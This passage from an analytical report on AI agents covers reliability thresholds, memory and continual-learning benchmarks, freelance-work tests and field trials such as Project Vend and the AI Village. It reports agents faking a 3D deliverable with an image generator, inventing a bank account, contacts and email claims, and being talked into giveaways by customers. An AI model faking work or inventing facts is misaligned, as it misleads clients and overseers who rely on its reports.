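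Past about 90%, then, most of the remaining saving comes from not checking. A simple rule is to stop checking when the failure rate times the cost of an uncaught failure is less than the cost of a check. The costs below are invented, and the rule assumes that checks catch every failure.

| Work | Cost of a check | Cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | $10 | $40 | 75% |
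| Employee's expense claim | $5 | $100 | 95% |
| Month-end accounts | $300 | $30,000 | 99% |
| Very large payment | $50 | $500,000 | 99.99% |

People don't reach 99.99% either, which is why many companies require two signatures on a large payment. A fair comparison is between the agent and the whole human process, including its checks. Repeated tasks need a stricter standard, because an agent that gets 99% of months right has an 11% chance of getting at least one month wrong in a year.

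Averages can also make an agent look better or worse than it is. If an agent nearly always succeeds on some recognisable kinds of task and fails on others, as METR's repeated runs suggest, a company could stop supervising it on the first kind well before its overall success rate reached 99%. This doesn't seem to work for accounting yet, since the models in Benchek and colleagues' test hardly ever got a task entirely right on every attempt.

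Agents that deal with strangers are harder to leave unsupervised. Customers can sometimes talk a company's chatbot into an unreasonable discount, and a trick that works once will probably keep working until the developer blocks it. A 1% failure rate in ordinary conversations may therefore not predict the losses once people learn such a trick. *Current Limitations of LLMs* concludes that such agents need either a tightly scripted job, such as taking pizza orders, or a person to review their decisions.

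METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon would double about every four months, as on the METR-type curve in the earlier table. It has to double eight times to grow from 4 minutes to 16 hours, which would take 32 months, so an agent could do two days of tidy software work with 99% reliability around the end of 2028. Agents would probably take longer to reach that level on the messier tasks inside OpenAI, where Naam puts even the 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

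## Whether models can learn on the job

An agent can be very reliable in general and still make mistakes at a particular company because nobody has told it how that company works. People who are new to a company have the same problem, which is partly why METR's contractors may be up to ten times slower than a specialist.

### What a new employee learns in six months

An accountant who joins a company in January knows a lot by July that wasn't in her training. She knows which supplier bills late, how the finance director likes budget differences explained, whom to ask about a missing receipt, and which shortcut caused trouble in March. She has also become quicker at spotting figures that look wrong, though she may be unable to say how.

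A model could keep what it learns on the job in its context window (the text it can consider at once), in notes or a searchable store outside the model, or in its weights. The choice depends partly on how much there is to keep. Here is a rough estimate for 120 working days.

| Source | Assumption per day | Words in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and calls | 2 hours at 150 words a minute | 2.2 million |
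| Email and messages | 1 hour's reading at 200 words a minute | 1.4 million |
| Documents | 1 hour's reading at 200 words a minute | 1.4 million |
| **Total** | 42,000 words | **5 million** |

At four tokens for every three words, this is about 6.7 million tokens. At that rate, a context window of 1 million tokens, about what leading models offer, would fill in under four weeks. The assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, but Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood is about 30,000 a day, so the total is probably about right.

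The estimate leaves out what she sees on her screen. *Current Limitations of LLMs* puts a high-definition video frame at about 2,000 tokens. One screenshot every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would add about 690 million tokens, nearly all of them useless. Any system that learns from office work therefore has to choose what to keep.

### Keeping everything in the context window

For each token in its input, a language model computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines information from them. A correction earlier in the input can therefore affect the next sentence the model writes, with no change to its weights. But as Patel found, the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless the software running it supplies the text again.

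Long inputs are expensive. In the basic design, doubling the input roughly quadruples the work of comparing tokens with each other. At the price used in *Current Limitations of LLMs*, $5 per million tokens, an agent with a full window of 1 million tokens would cost $1,000 for 200 actions, because each action requires the whole input. Discounts for repeated input can reduce this considerably, but a 50-word note would still be far cheaper.

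The typical failure is a missed fact. In July, *Current Limitations of LLMs* reported that models became worse at recalling even one fact from very long inputs, and that combining several was still partly unsolved at 1 million tokens. Recall seems to have improved since. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with up to 1 million. The test hides eight similar passages in a long conversation and has the model reproduce a particular one. Office work is harder because the agent must recognize, without being told, that a remark from February, for example, matters for the invoice it is processing.

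### Keeping notes

When a conversation gets too long, a harness can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The harness can also save notes to a file or database. Before a new task, software searches for notes that resemble the task and adds them to the model's input.

Notes take little space to store, and an accountant can read them and delete the wrong ones. But it is hard to know which details will matter later. A March summary such as "supplier accounts reconciled" may omit the late bill that explains an odd figure in April. Suppose each summary keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, and the harness discards the original text. With a window of 1 million tokens, six months of office work would take about six rounds of summarising and leave 53% of those details (0.9^6).

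A searchable archive avoids this loss, but the search has to find the right document. A search for one supplier's name may miss a note that all Polish suppliers close for a week in August. *Current Limitations of LLMs* adds that notes can preserve an old assumption, which the model then has trouble revising when new evidence contradicts it.

Notes do help in some cases. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents with fixed weights an external memory that turned each completed episode into general rules. They tested it with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Success rates rose over repeated trials as the memory filled, whether the agents received corrections or only learned if they had succeeded. Without this memory, the same models didn't improve. The researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result. Recurring requests are also probably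 the easiest case for written rules.

### Changing the weights

Knowledge stored in a model's weights takes up no room in the context window. It might also affect the model's judgement in cases where nobody would think to search for a note. But the same weights store all the model's other knowledge, so training on one company's accounts could overwrite what it learned about tax law. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

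*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models forget more when an update changes them more. Developers can limit this by training a small adapter, a set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The same study found that models used a new fact better after training on varied examples of it than after repetition. Forgetting was sometimes incomplete, since a model could stop giving a fact as its answer but still assign it a higher probability than before learning it. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger models forget more, so scale may not fix the problem.

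Training takes computation, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing certification is the bigger drawback. Developers and customers test one exact set of weights, and their safety reviews and approvals apply only to that set. A company whose agent changed every night would have to decide after each change how much of the testing to repeat.

### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

AISI suggested two memory tests as indicators. One of them, LoCoMo, uses conversations of 9,000 to 16,000 tokens, each spread over as many as 35 sessions. The model answers questions about a single remark, about several remarks it has to combine, or about when something happened, and some questions are meant to mislead it.

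*MemFit* (2026) describes LongMemEval-S as a set of 500 questions, each about a separate chat history of around 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Some questions concern facts that changed during the history, so the model has to use the latest version. LongMemEval also tests whether a model declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the information.

By early 2026, some models scored almost perfectly on LoCoMo, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). The same models got only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena, which tests agents on tasks, such as navigating websites, where later steps depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

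Other scores are hard to compare. *Memori* (2026) leaves out LoCoMo's trap questions, which an employer would care a lot about, to match other published results. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its words overlap enough with the reference answer, while *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) has a language model judge it. On LongMemEval-S, *MemFit* uses GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, both to answer and to grade, because earlier studies did. This allows a fair comparison between memory programs but shows little about what the best models of 2026 can remember.

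Both tests are also now small compared with models' context windows. A window of 1 million tokens could hold LoCoMo's longest conversation 60 times over, or eight LongMemEval-S histories. *Memanto* (2026) notes that as windows grow, scores increasingly depend on the model's reasoning instead of the design of its memory. A newer test, BEAM, goes up to 10 million tokens, which is more than the accountant's six months. But *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that BEAM, like LoCoMo and LongMemEval, tests how a model answers questions, not how it acts. An agent could correctly answer that a supplier bills late, then close the month's books without allowing for the bill.

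### Testing agents on connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on work that more closely resembles a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one sequence, an engineer lists the fixes to a processor design, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a repair and write a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but its harness can keep notes and reusable procedures from one assignment to the next.

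The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These results do not necessarily show a failure to learn, because an agent that learned nothing and passed 75% of the assignments it reached would finish about 24% of the sequences (0.75^5).

The grading is also strict. A submission must satisfy every item on its checklist, and checklists average 27 items. The grading model agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If its disagreements were independent, it would disagree with people on at least one item in more than half of the assignments. One item wrongly marked as failed is enough to end a sequence.

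*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring how much the agents gained from earlier sequences would require comparing them with identical agents whose memory was wiped before each sequence. The harness clearly matters in some way, since with the same six models and a second try, one harness averaged 28% of assignments and another 17%.

### A model that writes its own study notes

AISI's other indicator was a method by which a model changes its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage and had it write a list of implications. Software trained a small adapter on this list to put the passage's content into the weights, then tested the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. The score served as the reward. The model wrote five lists for each passage, and further training made it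 more likely to write lists like the one that scored highest.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own first lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Lists it had learned to write | 47.0% | 43.8% |

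Training on the passage alone hardly helped, while training on good study material helped a lot. Impressively, a small model learned to write slightly better material for itself than GPT-4.1 did. Even so, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, though it could understand the same passages well when they were in its context window. For plain facts, saving a note for the model to read later would have worked better than training.

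Zweiger and colleagues also had an even smaller model choose its own training settings for ARC puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but they tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

The method doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse. Testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds, and the training needs a set of questions for every passage, which office emails don't come with. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures the effect of each proposed update and rejects or shrinks those that cause too much forgetting.

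### Newer methods, and what products use

The most useful comparison of the past year is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods under the same rules, mostly with one small model. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions, and others trained its weights. One way of training the weights was self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while pulling it towards its own previous answers.

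| Situation | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Self-distillation kept or improved all three | Rewritten instructions helped with finance, but the gain nearly vanished after biology |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning picked up changes without much damage | Self-distillation halved accuracy on facts that hadn't changed |
| Six years of company filings, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation improved predictions for later years | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions made them worse |
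| Chains of actions in an email program | A written playbook and training on examples both helped | Success still fell sharply as chains got longer |

A method that retains old knowledge well can thus be bad at replacing it, and an employee has to do both. The study concludes that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of these situations. That may not hold for the best models, which would probably write better instructions and use them better.

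*CLaaS* describes a system that updates a model's weights after deployment, using feedback on its work, and mixes in past experience to limit forgetting. Such systems are still mostly research projects. Claude Cowork and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, learn through the harness, not through weight updates. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, they follow preset procedures for saving memories and skills, but can choose what to keep within them. There is little public sign that leading products yet use the weight-changing methods AISI wanted to see outside the laboratory.

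### Learning a game in an afternoon

ARC-AGI-3's games come without instructions, so they test how quickly an agent can learn in an unfamiliar setting. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own context management.

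Astra had the same weights on both harnesses. On the standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. OpenAI had found in July that without these features, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Sol also could no longer see the oldest moves once a game's history passed 175,000 characters.

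The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra could nearly always work out the rules, but often lost what it had worked out. Even at maximum reasoning effort, it scored only 62.7% on the standard harness, compared with 98.6% on OpenAI's. With no extra reasoning, it still scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness, which was also cheaper to run. ARC Prize found that with OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

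Other developers report similar effects. Strands Agents, an open-source project, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, and NVIDIA claims 100% with the same model. These systems also gave the model tools or other help, so memory may explain only part of the gain.

The standard score matters more for learning on the job, because an agent can't keep six months of hidden reasoning in its context window. It has to decide what to write down, and Astra's notes were often not good enough. Even a score of 99.9% doesn't measure lasting learning, because each game is short, has fixed rules, and doesn't test what the agent remembers a month later. An agent could master every new game in an afternoon and still forget it overnight.

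### Whether the weights have to keep learning

Patel and some of the experts AISI interviewed think AGI needs continual learning. AISI named better use of context windows and fast adaptation of the weights as two ways to improve adaptability. The dispute is mainly about whether better use of context windows would be enough.

The best argument for changing a model's weights is that people can't put some skills into words. If an accountant can't explain why a figure looks wrong, she can't write the reason down for herself or for an agent. An agent also has to find and reread its notes for every task, and the notes may contradict each other as they pile up. Akinrele and colleagues likewise see external memory as a poor substitute for an internal state that keeps developing.

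People who favour notes can reply that a model doesn't have to learn the way an accountant does. Astra already learns new games quickly with fixed weights, and a better model may recognise odd figures without any experience of the company. Notes also take effect at once and don't invalidate earlier safety tests. If an employer switches to a newer model, the new model can read the old notes, whereas an adapter trained for the old model would usually need retraining.

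Frequent retraining would help with some of the remaining gaps. A developer who releases a new model every few months can teach it new tax rules and better accounting habits, but can't teach it which of a company's suppliers is usually late without access to that company's records. Notes seem good enough for most facts and preferences of that kind, though it is much less clear whether they can replace judgement gained through practice.

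An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have four copies of one agent do the same company's accounts for six months, with the same corrections and computing budget. One copy would start each day with no memory, one would keep notes and a searchable archive, one would update its weights every night, and one would do both. Some newly hired accountants would do the same work for comparison.

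*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* supplies suitable measures. If *R*(*i*, *k*) is the success rate on month *k*'s tasks after *i* months of experience, then *R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*) measures how much the agent's earlier experience helps with work it hasn't yet seen. If an agent with five months of experience succeeds at 70% of June's tasks and a fresh copy succeeds at 50%, the gain is 20 percentage points. *R*(6, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*) measures forgetting, and is negative if the agent has become worse at month *k*'s tasks by the end of the six months. The tasks should include details that nobody had marked as worth remembering.

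Six months is a long time to test one model when developers replace theirs so often. Researchers could shorten the test by having the agents work through a company's old records in a few days, but those records can't show how a supplier would have answered a different email.

If the copy with notes improved as much as the new accountants, automation wouldn't require continually updating a model's weights, at least in accounting. If it stopped improving after a month or two while the copies with changing weights kept improving, that would be strong evidence for the experts who insist on continual learning. If all the copies leveled off early, neither notes nor current methods of updating weights would be enough.

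## How models perform on complete paid projects and in real settings

A client who commissions a floor plan cares only whether she can use it, not whether an agent failed because of its memory, its vision or one careless mistake. Some researchers therefore grade AI systems on complete paid projects, and a few have let agents run a small shop or raise money from strangers.

### Freelance projects with a known price

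The best-known test of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers supplied 550 projects, each with a brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The researchers removed unsuitable projects and added some from other sources, leaving a final set of 240 worth $143,991 in total. The average project cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

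Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They don't use a checklist, because the team found that an agent could satisfy every item and still produce unprofessional work. They also forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but even careless evaluators would mostly agree when nearly everything fails. If two people each passed a random 3% of deliverables, they would agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the team re-examined every deliverable that passed, and that two of its members reviewed work from 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But finding none in 50 projects only rules out a rate of wrongful rejection above about 6%, more than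 twice the best score at launch.

The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so its automation rate also isn't an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. The Index excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. It also excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes the rate higher.

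### From 2.5% to about 16%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects (2.5%). These were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of all 240.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which run the Index together, now list it as 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the first figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could grade the rest. The percentages fit 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so evaluators most likely graded the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

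The difference hardly matters, since a random sample of 240 projects would have a margin of error of almost five percentage points, but the rise from 2.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. At launch, agents in the computer-use setup had one hour by default, and computation cost an average of $2.34 per deliverable. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours and at least $50. But Brand and Burnham report that the organisers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Better models therefore seem to explain much of the rise. Rerunning an old model under July's conditions would show how much of it came from the conditions instead.

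Anthropic's later table lists an automation rate of 41.3%, which would mean that the best rate had more than doubled again since July. That figure comes from a vendor, not from the organisers.

In the July results, success rates on the Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, agents fail more often as tasks get longer, as expected if small errors compound. The Center for AI Safety points out that models can finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. There are still few successes to analyse, so a weak effect of length could be hard to detect. But the kind of work clearly matters a great deal, and a single time horizon would poorly summarise what models can do for freelance clients.

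### Why the projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators wrote down in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A deliverable could have several problems, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes; missing files |
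| Technical faults | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files; unusable formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

A person would notice most of these problems within seconds. Mazeika and colleagues think many of the failures happened because agents couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The agents did better when they could do most of the work through text, code or image generation. Their successes included reports, logos, advertisements, interactive charts and some audio editing.

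One apartment project shows how much can go wrong. The client supplies a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs and extra measurements. He wants a clean digital tracing of the plan, six furniture layouts in feet and inches, and three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images and the 3D model used to make them. For the layout the designer recommends, he also wants separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. The professional reported spending 22 hours on the project.

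Nearly all of these files show the same walls, so if an agent misreads a measurement while tracing the plan, the furniture may not fit in any of the six layouts, even if each layout looks fine by itself.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the client couldn't have used it to view the room from another side or try different tiles. Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept as finished.

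The fake picture also helps explain why the organisers still need human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and assessed whether a client would accept them. The team adjusted the judge's standard until it passed older models' work at the same rate as human evaluators did, then tried it on newer models' work.

| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the AI judge |
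|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores were far too high, probably because judging this work requires operating professional software, which current agents do badly. Using such a judge to reward models in training would risk teaching them to fake work more convincingly. The critic agent that reviewed drafts during the July tests may have had the same weakness, although the Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results.

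### Three tests of professional work

GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam cover more office and technical work than the Index. They differ in who set the tasks and what counts as success.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | OpenAI, with tasks by experts in each occupation | Mercor, with tasks by bankers, consultants and lawyers | A group led by UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation, with over 40 academic institutions |
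| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from three professions | 122 public tasks, from 55 sub-industries |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | An AI checks the answer against a rubric | Software checks the result against a hidden reference |
| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

A typical GDPval task is to prepare a medical equipment quote for a customer, using a price spreadsheet and some standards that the agent has to find online. In APEX-Agents, an agent may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, working from a folder that also contains another client's files. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a test whose tasks include laying out a circuit board, finding out why a payment system keeps failing, and calculating legal fees from a billing register.

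The scores from February are old by AI standards, and the newer ones aren't directly comparable. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on GDPval-AA v2, a third-party version of GDPval, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. But these ratings compare models with each other. When Brand and Burnham examined GDPval-AA, it didn't use the human experts' work, so it couldn't show whether a model was better than a professional. The closest newer figure for APEX-Agents is from The Aggregate Digest, which reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.0% on "Mercor APEX". Mercor has several tests with APEX in the name, so this may be a different one.

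Agents' Last Exam has the most recent results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro, tied at 43.4%, and Astra at 42.6%. First and fourth place are only four tasks apart, so the order doesn't mean much. The organisers replace some of the tasks about every six months, so scores from the June 2026 launch can't be compared with scores on version 1.1. Within version 1.1, OpenAI's models went from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42.6% for Astra with the same harness, a gain of 15 tasks.

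The test also gives partial credit, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% on that measure. If it got full credit for every task it completed, it averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. Models now do a large part of many professional tasks without finishing them correctly. How useful that work is depends on how easily a person can find and fix the remaining faults.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human expert on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It used more reasoning effort on GDPval, but that can't explain a gap this large. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks, but differences in scoring also contribute.

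GDPval counts a tie as a success, so GPT-5.2's 71% combines 50% wins and 21% ties. GDPval's experts choose the work they prefer, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how they choose. They might judge as a customer with money at stake would, or they might favour the tidier document. Evaluators for the Index decide whether a client would accept the work, so a single unusable file can cause an otherwise good project to fail.

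Designers also choose tasks with models' abilities in mind. Mercor's reviewers revised APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI, and the Index left out writing that AI could already do. This is reasonable, because a test on which every model scores 95% wouldn't tell researchers much, but it means that low scores on new benchmarks partly reflect the search for things models can't do. GDPval aimed for broad coverage instead, which may be one reason its scores are higher.

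An agent's performance also depends on its tools. Many designers use Photoshop, but it doesn't run on the Linux desktops that the Index gives its agents, so the agents have to use alternatives such as GIMP. Snorkel AI also lists results from MBABench 2.0, which tests whether models can build financial models in spreadsheets. Astra completed 15.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

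That result weakens the common explanation that models score low on the Index only because it includes video and 3D design. Spreadsheets contain mostly text and numbers, yet Astra scored 15.8% on MBABench, below the 20.8% that Anthropic's table gives it on the Index. The tests use different standards, so the scores don't show that spreadsheets are harder than animation. But they suggest that better vision alone wouldn't bring models to a professional standard on office work.

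### What a perfect score would leave out

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Index wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because for each task somebody has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files. In GDPval and the Index, the agent gets only the information it needs. In APEX-Agents, that information is mixed in with irrelevant documents, which is more realistic, but the instructions are still complete.

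Deciding what to do may be the harder part of an accountant's job. An agent that can reconcile two supplier accounts on request is useful, but an accountant may also notice that a third supplier has stopped sending invoices, find out whether the company still owes it money, and decide that this is more urgent than her assigned task. A test that begins with a complete brief can't measure an agent's ability to find and prioritize work in this way.

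The argument is stronger for employees than for freelancers. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that freelance projects often come with a self-contained brief, so an agent with a near-perfect score on the Index could plausibly take over many of them. The argument is also only about what the tests can prove. A model with perfect scores might also be good at the rest of the job, since the same improvements might help with both.

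Epoch AI has tried to test more of the job by using tasks from its own work, in which agents have to gather context themselves. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher there, to automate his own job. AI failed every task he gave it, and he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The best models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October 2026, which suggests progress, but none that Hong tested a month later met the standard for an employee. As with Agents' Last Exam, a model can meet most of the criteria and still leave a lot for someone to fix.

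Existing tests also miss most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the official US list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more benchmark questions. Much of the gap is physical work, but the benchmarks also cover only 21 of the 51 occupations in office and administrative support, compared with 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics. Success in well-tested fields may not carry over to the others.

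### Claude runs a shop

AISI presumably had Anthropic's Project Vend in mind when it proposed running a vending machine as a field test. In that project, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work for an hourly fee.

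In "Project Vend", published in June 2025, Anthropic reported that the net worth of a shop run by an AI agent had fallen from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent ignored a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and around 1 April it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

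Sonnet 3.7 did some parts of running the shop well, such as finding suppliers of unusual products and refusing requests for dangerous items. Its worst business mistakes didn't involve difficult reasoning. It could easily have answered an exam question about whether to sell something below cost, but in the shop it had to remember to look up the cost while a customer was asking for a favour.

For a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent customer records, a better web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second agent acted as chief executive, and a third designed and sold merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

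The AI chief executive was of limited help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the manager shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both were built on the same model, and thought the compulsory checks helped more. Ordinary companies also rely on such checks, so an agent that needs them isn't necessarily worse than a new employee.

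Other weaknesses remained. The agent was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

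### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by a non-profit called Sage, gives agents more freedom and a wider range of goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they talk to each other in a shared chat while the public watches. In April 2025, Sage asked the first four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. They set up a fundraising page, promoted it on social media and raised about $2,000 in a month.

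The agents later organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. During the preparations, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist, and the agents wasted hours on it. For another goal, they recruited 39 people for an experiment but left out the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare. They could do many separate steps, such as writing a questionnaire and finding participants, but were much worse at noticing that the whole project no longer made sense.

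Sage kept adding newer models, which were generally better at using their computers and could therefore also bother more people. Over two weeks in late 2025, several Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or invented claims. On Christmas Day, an agent assigned to perform acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. This solved that problem but didn't teach them to judge when a message was welcome.

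### How much a single trial can show

Project Vend and the AI Village involve people who have their own aims and can change tactics, which matters a lot in business. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine company, an earlier Claude model more than quadrupled its starting money on average, although some runs went badly wrong. Project Vend's real shop lost money largely because its customers could plead with the agent for discounts, while the simulated customers could only buy more or less depending on the price.

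Field trials can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test. The designer of a shopkeeping benchmark would probably include pricing and restocking, but not a law about onions or a model promising to make a delivery in a blue blazer. Mistakes also have lasting effects in a real business, where a discount code keeps costing money until somebody cancels it. In a benchmark, mistakes in one task usually don't affect the next.

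But these results are hard to generalise. Anthropic's employees knew they were dealing with an AI, and many enjoyed trying to trick it. A shop in a railway station would have fewer such customers, though it might attract more serious fraud. The AI Village's audience may have been unusually willing to donate to a charity that AI agents had chosen. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the procedures between the two phases, so it is unclear which change made the shop profitable again.

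A single trial is better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. One invented bank account shows that an agent can invent one, but a run without serious mistakes doesn't show that they are rare. If an agent runs a shop for ten weeks without a serious mistake, its risk of making one could still be as high as 26% a week. Assuming the risk is the same and independent each week, an agent with that risk would get through ten weeks without a serious mistake about 5% of the time.

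Customers talked the shopkeeper into bad deals in Anthropic's office and again in a newsroom, which makes the finding more credible. A managing agent in the second phase didn't fully solve the problem. A company could reasonably expect the same weakness in an agent that handles refunds or negotiates with suppliers, at least until that agent has faced people who are trying to take advantage of it. The onion contract is much weaker evidence about agents' general knowledge of the law, since most human shopkeepers haven't heard of the ban on such contracts either.

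## Whether models produce original insight

"Insight" covers several abilities, and models are much better at some than at others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. A year earlier, most of the experts AISI interviewed had agreed that models' failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. The proof seems to refute them, but it may demonstrate only some of the abilities that insight covers.

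A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, form a hypothesis, find a solution, and recognise which results matter. Different people may do these things many years apart. Riemann asked how many primes there are below a given number, and formed the Riemann hypothesis while working on that question. Later mathematicians recognised how much else depended on it. Alpöge and Claude found the solution, which also took new ideas because they had to guess which methods might work, but they already knew the question was a good one.

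### What a machine-checked proof settles

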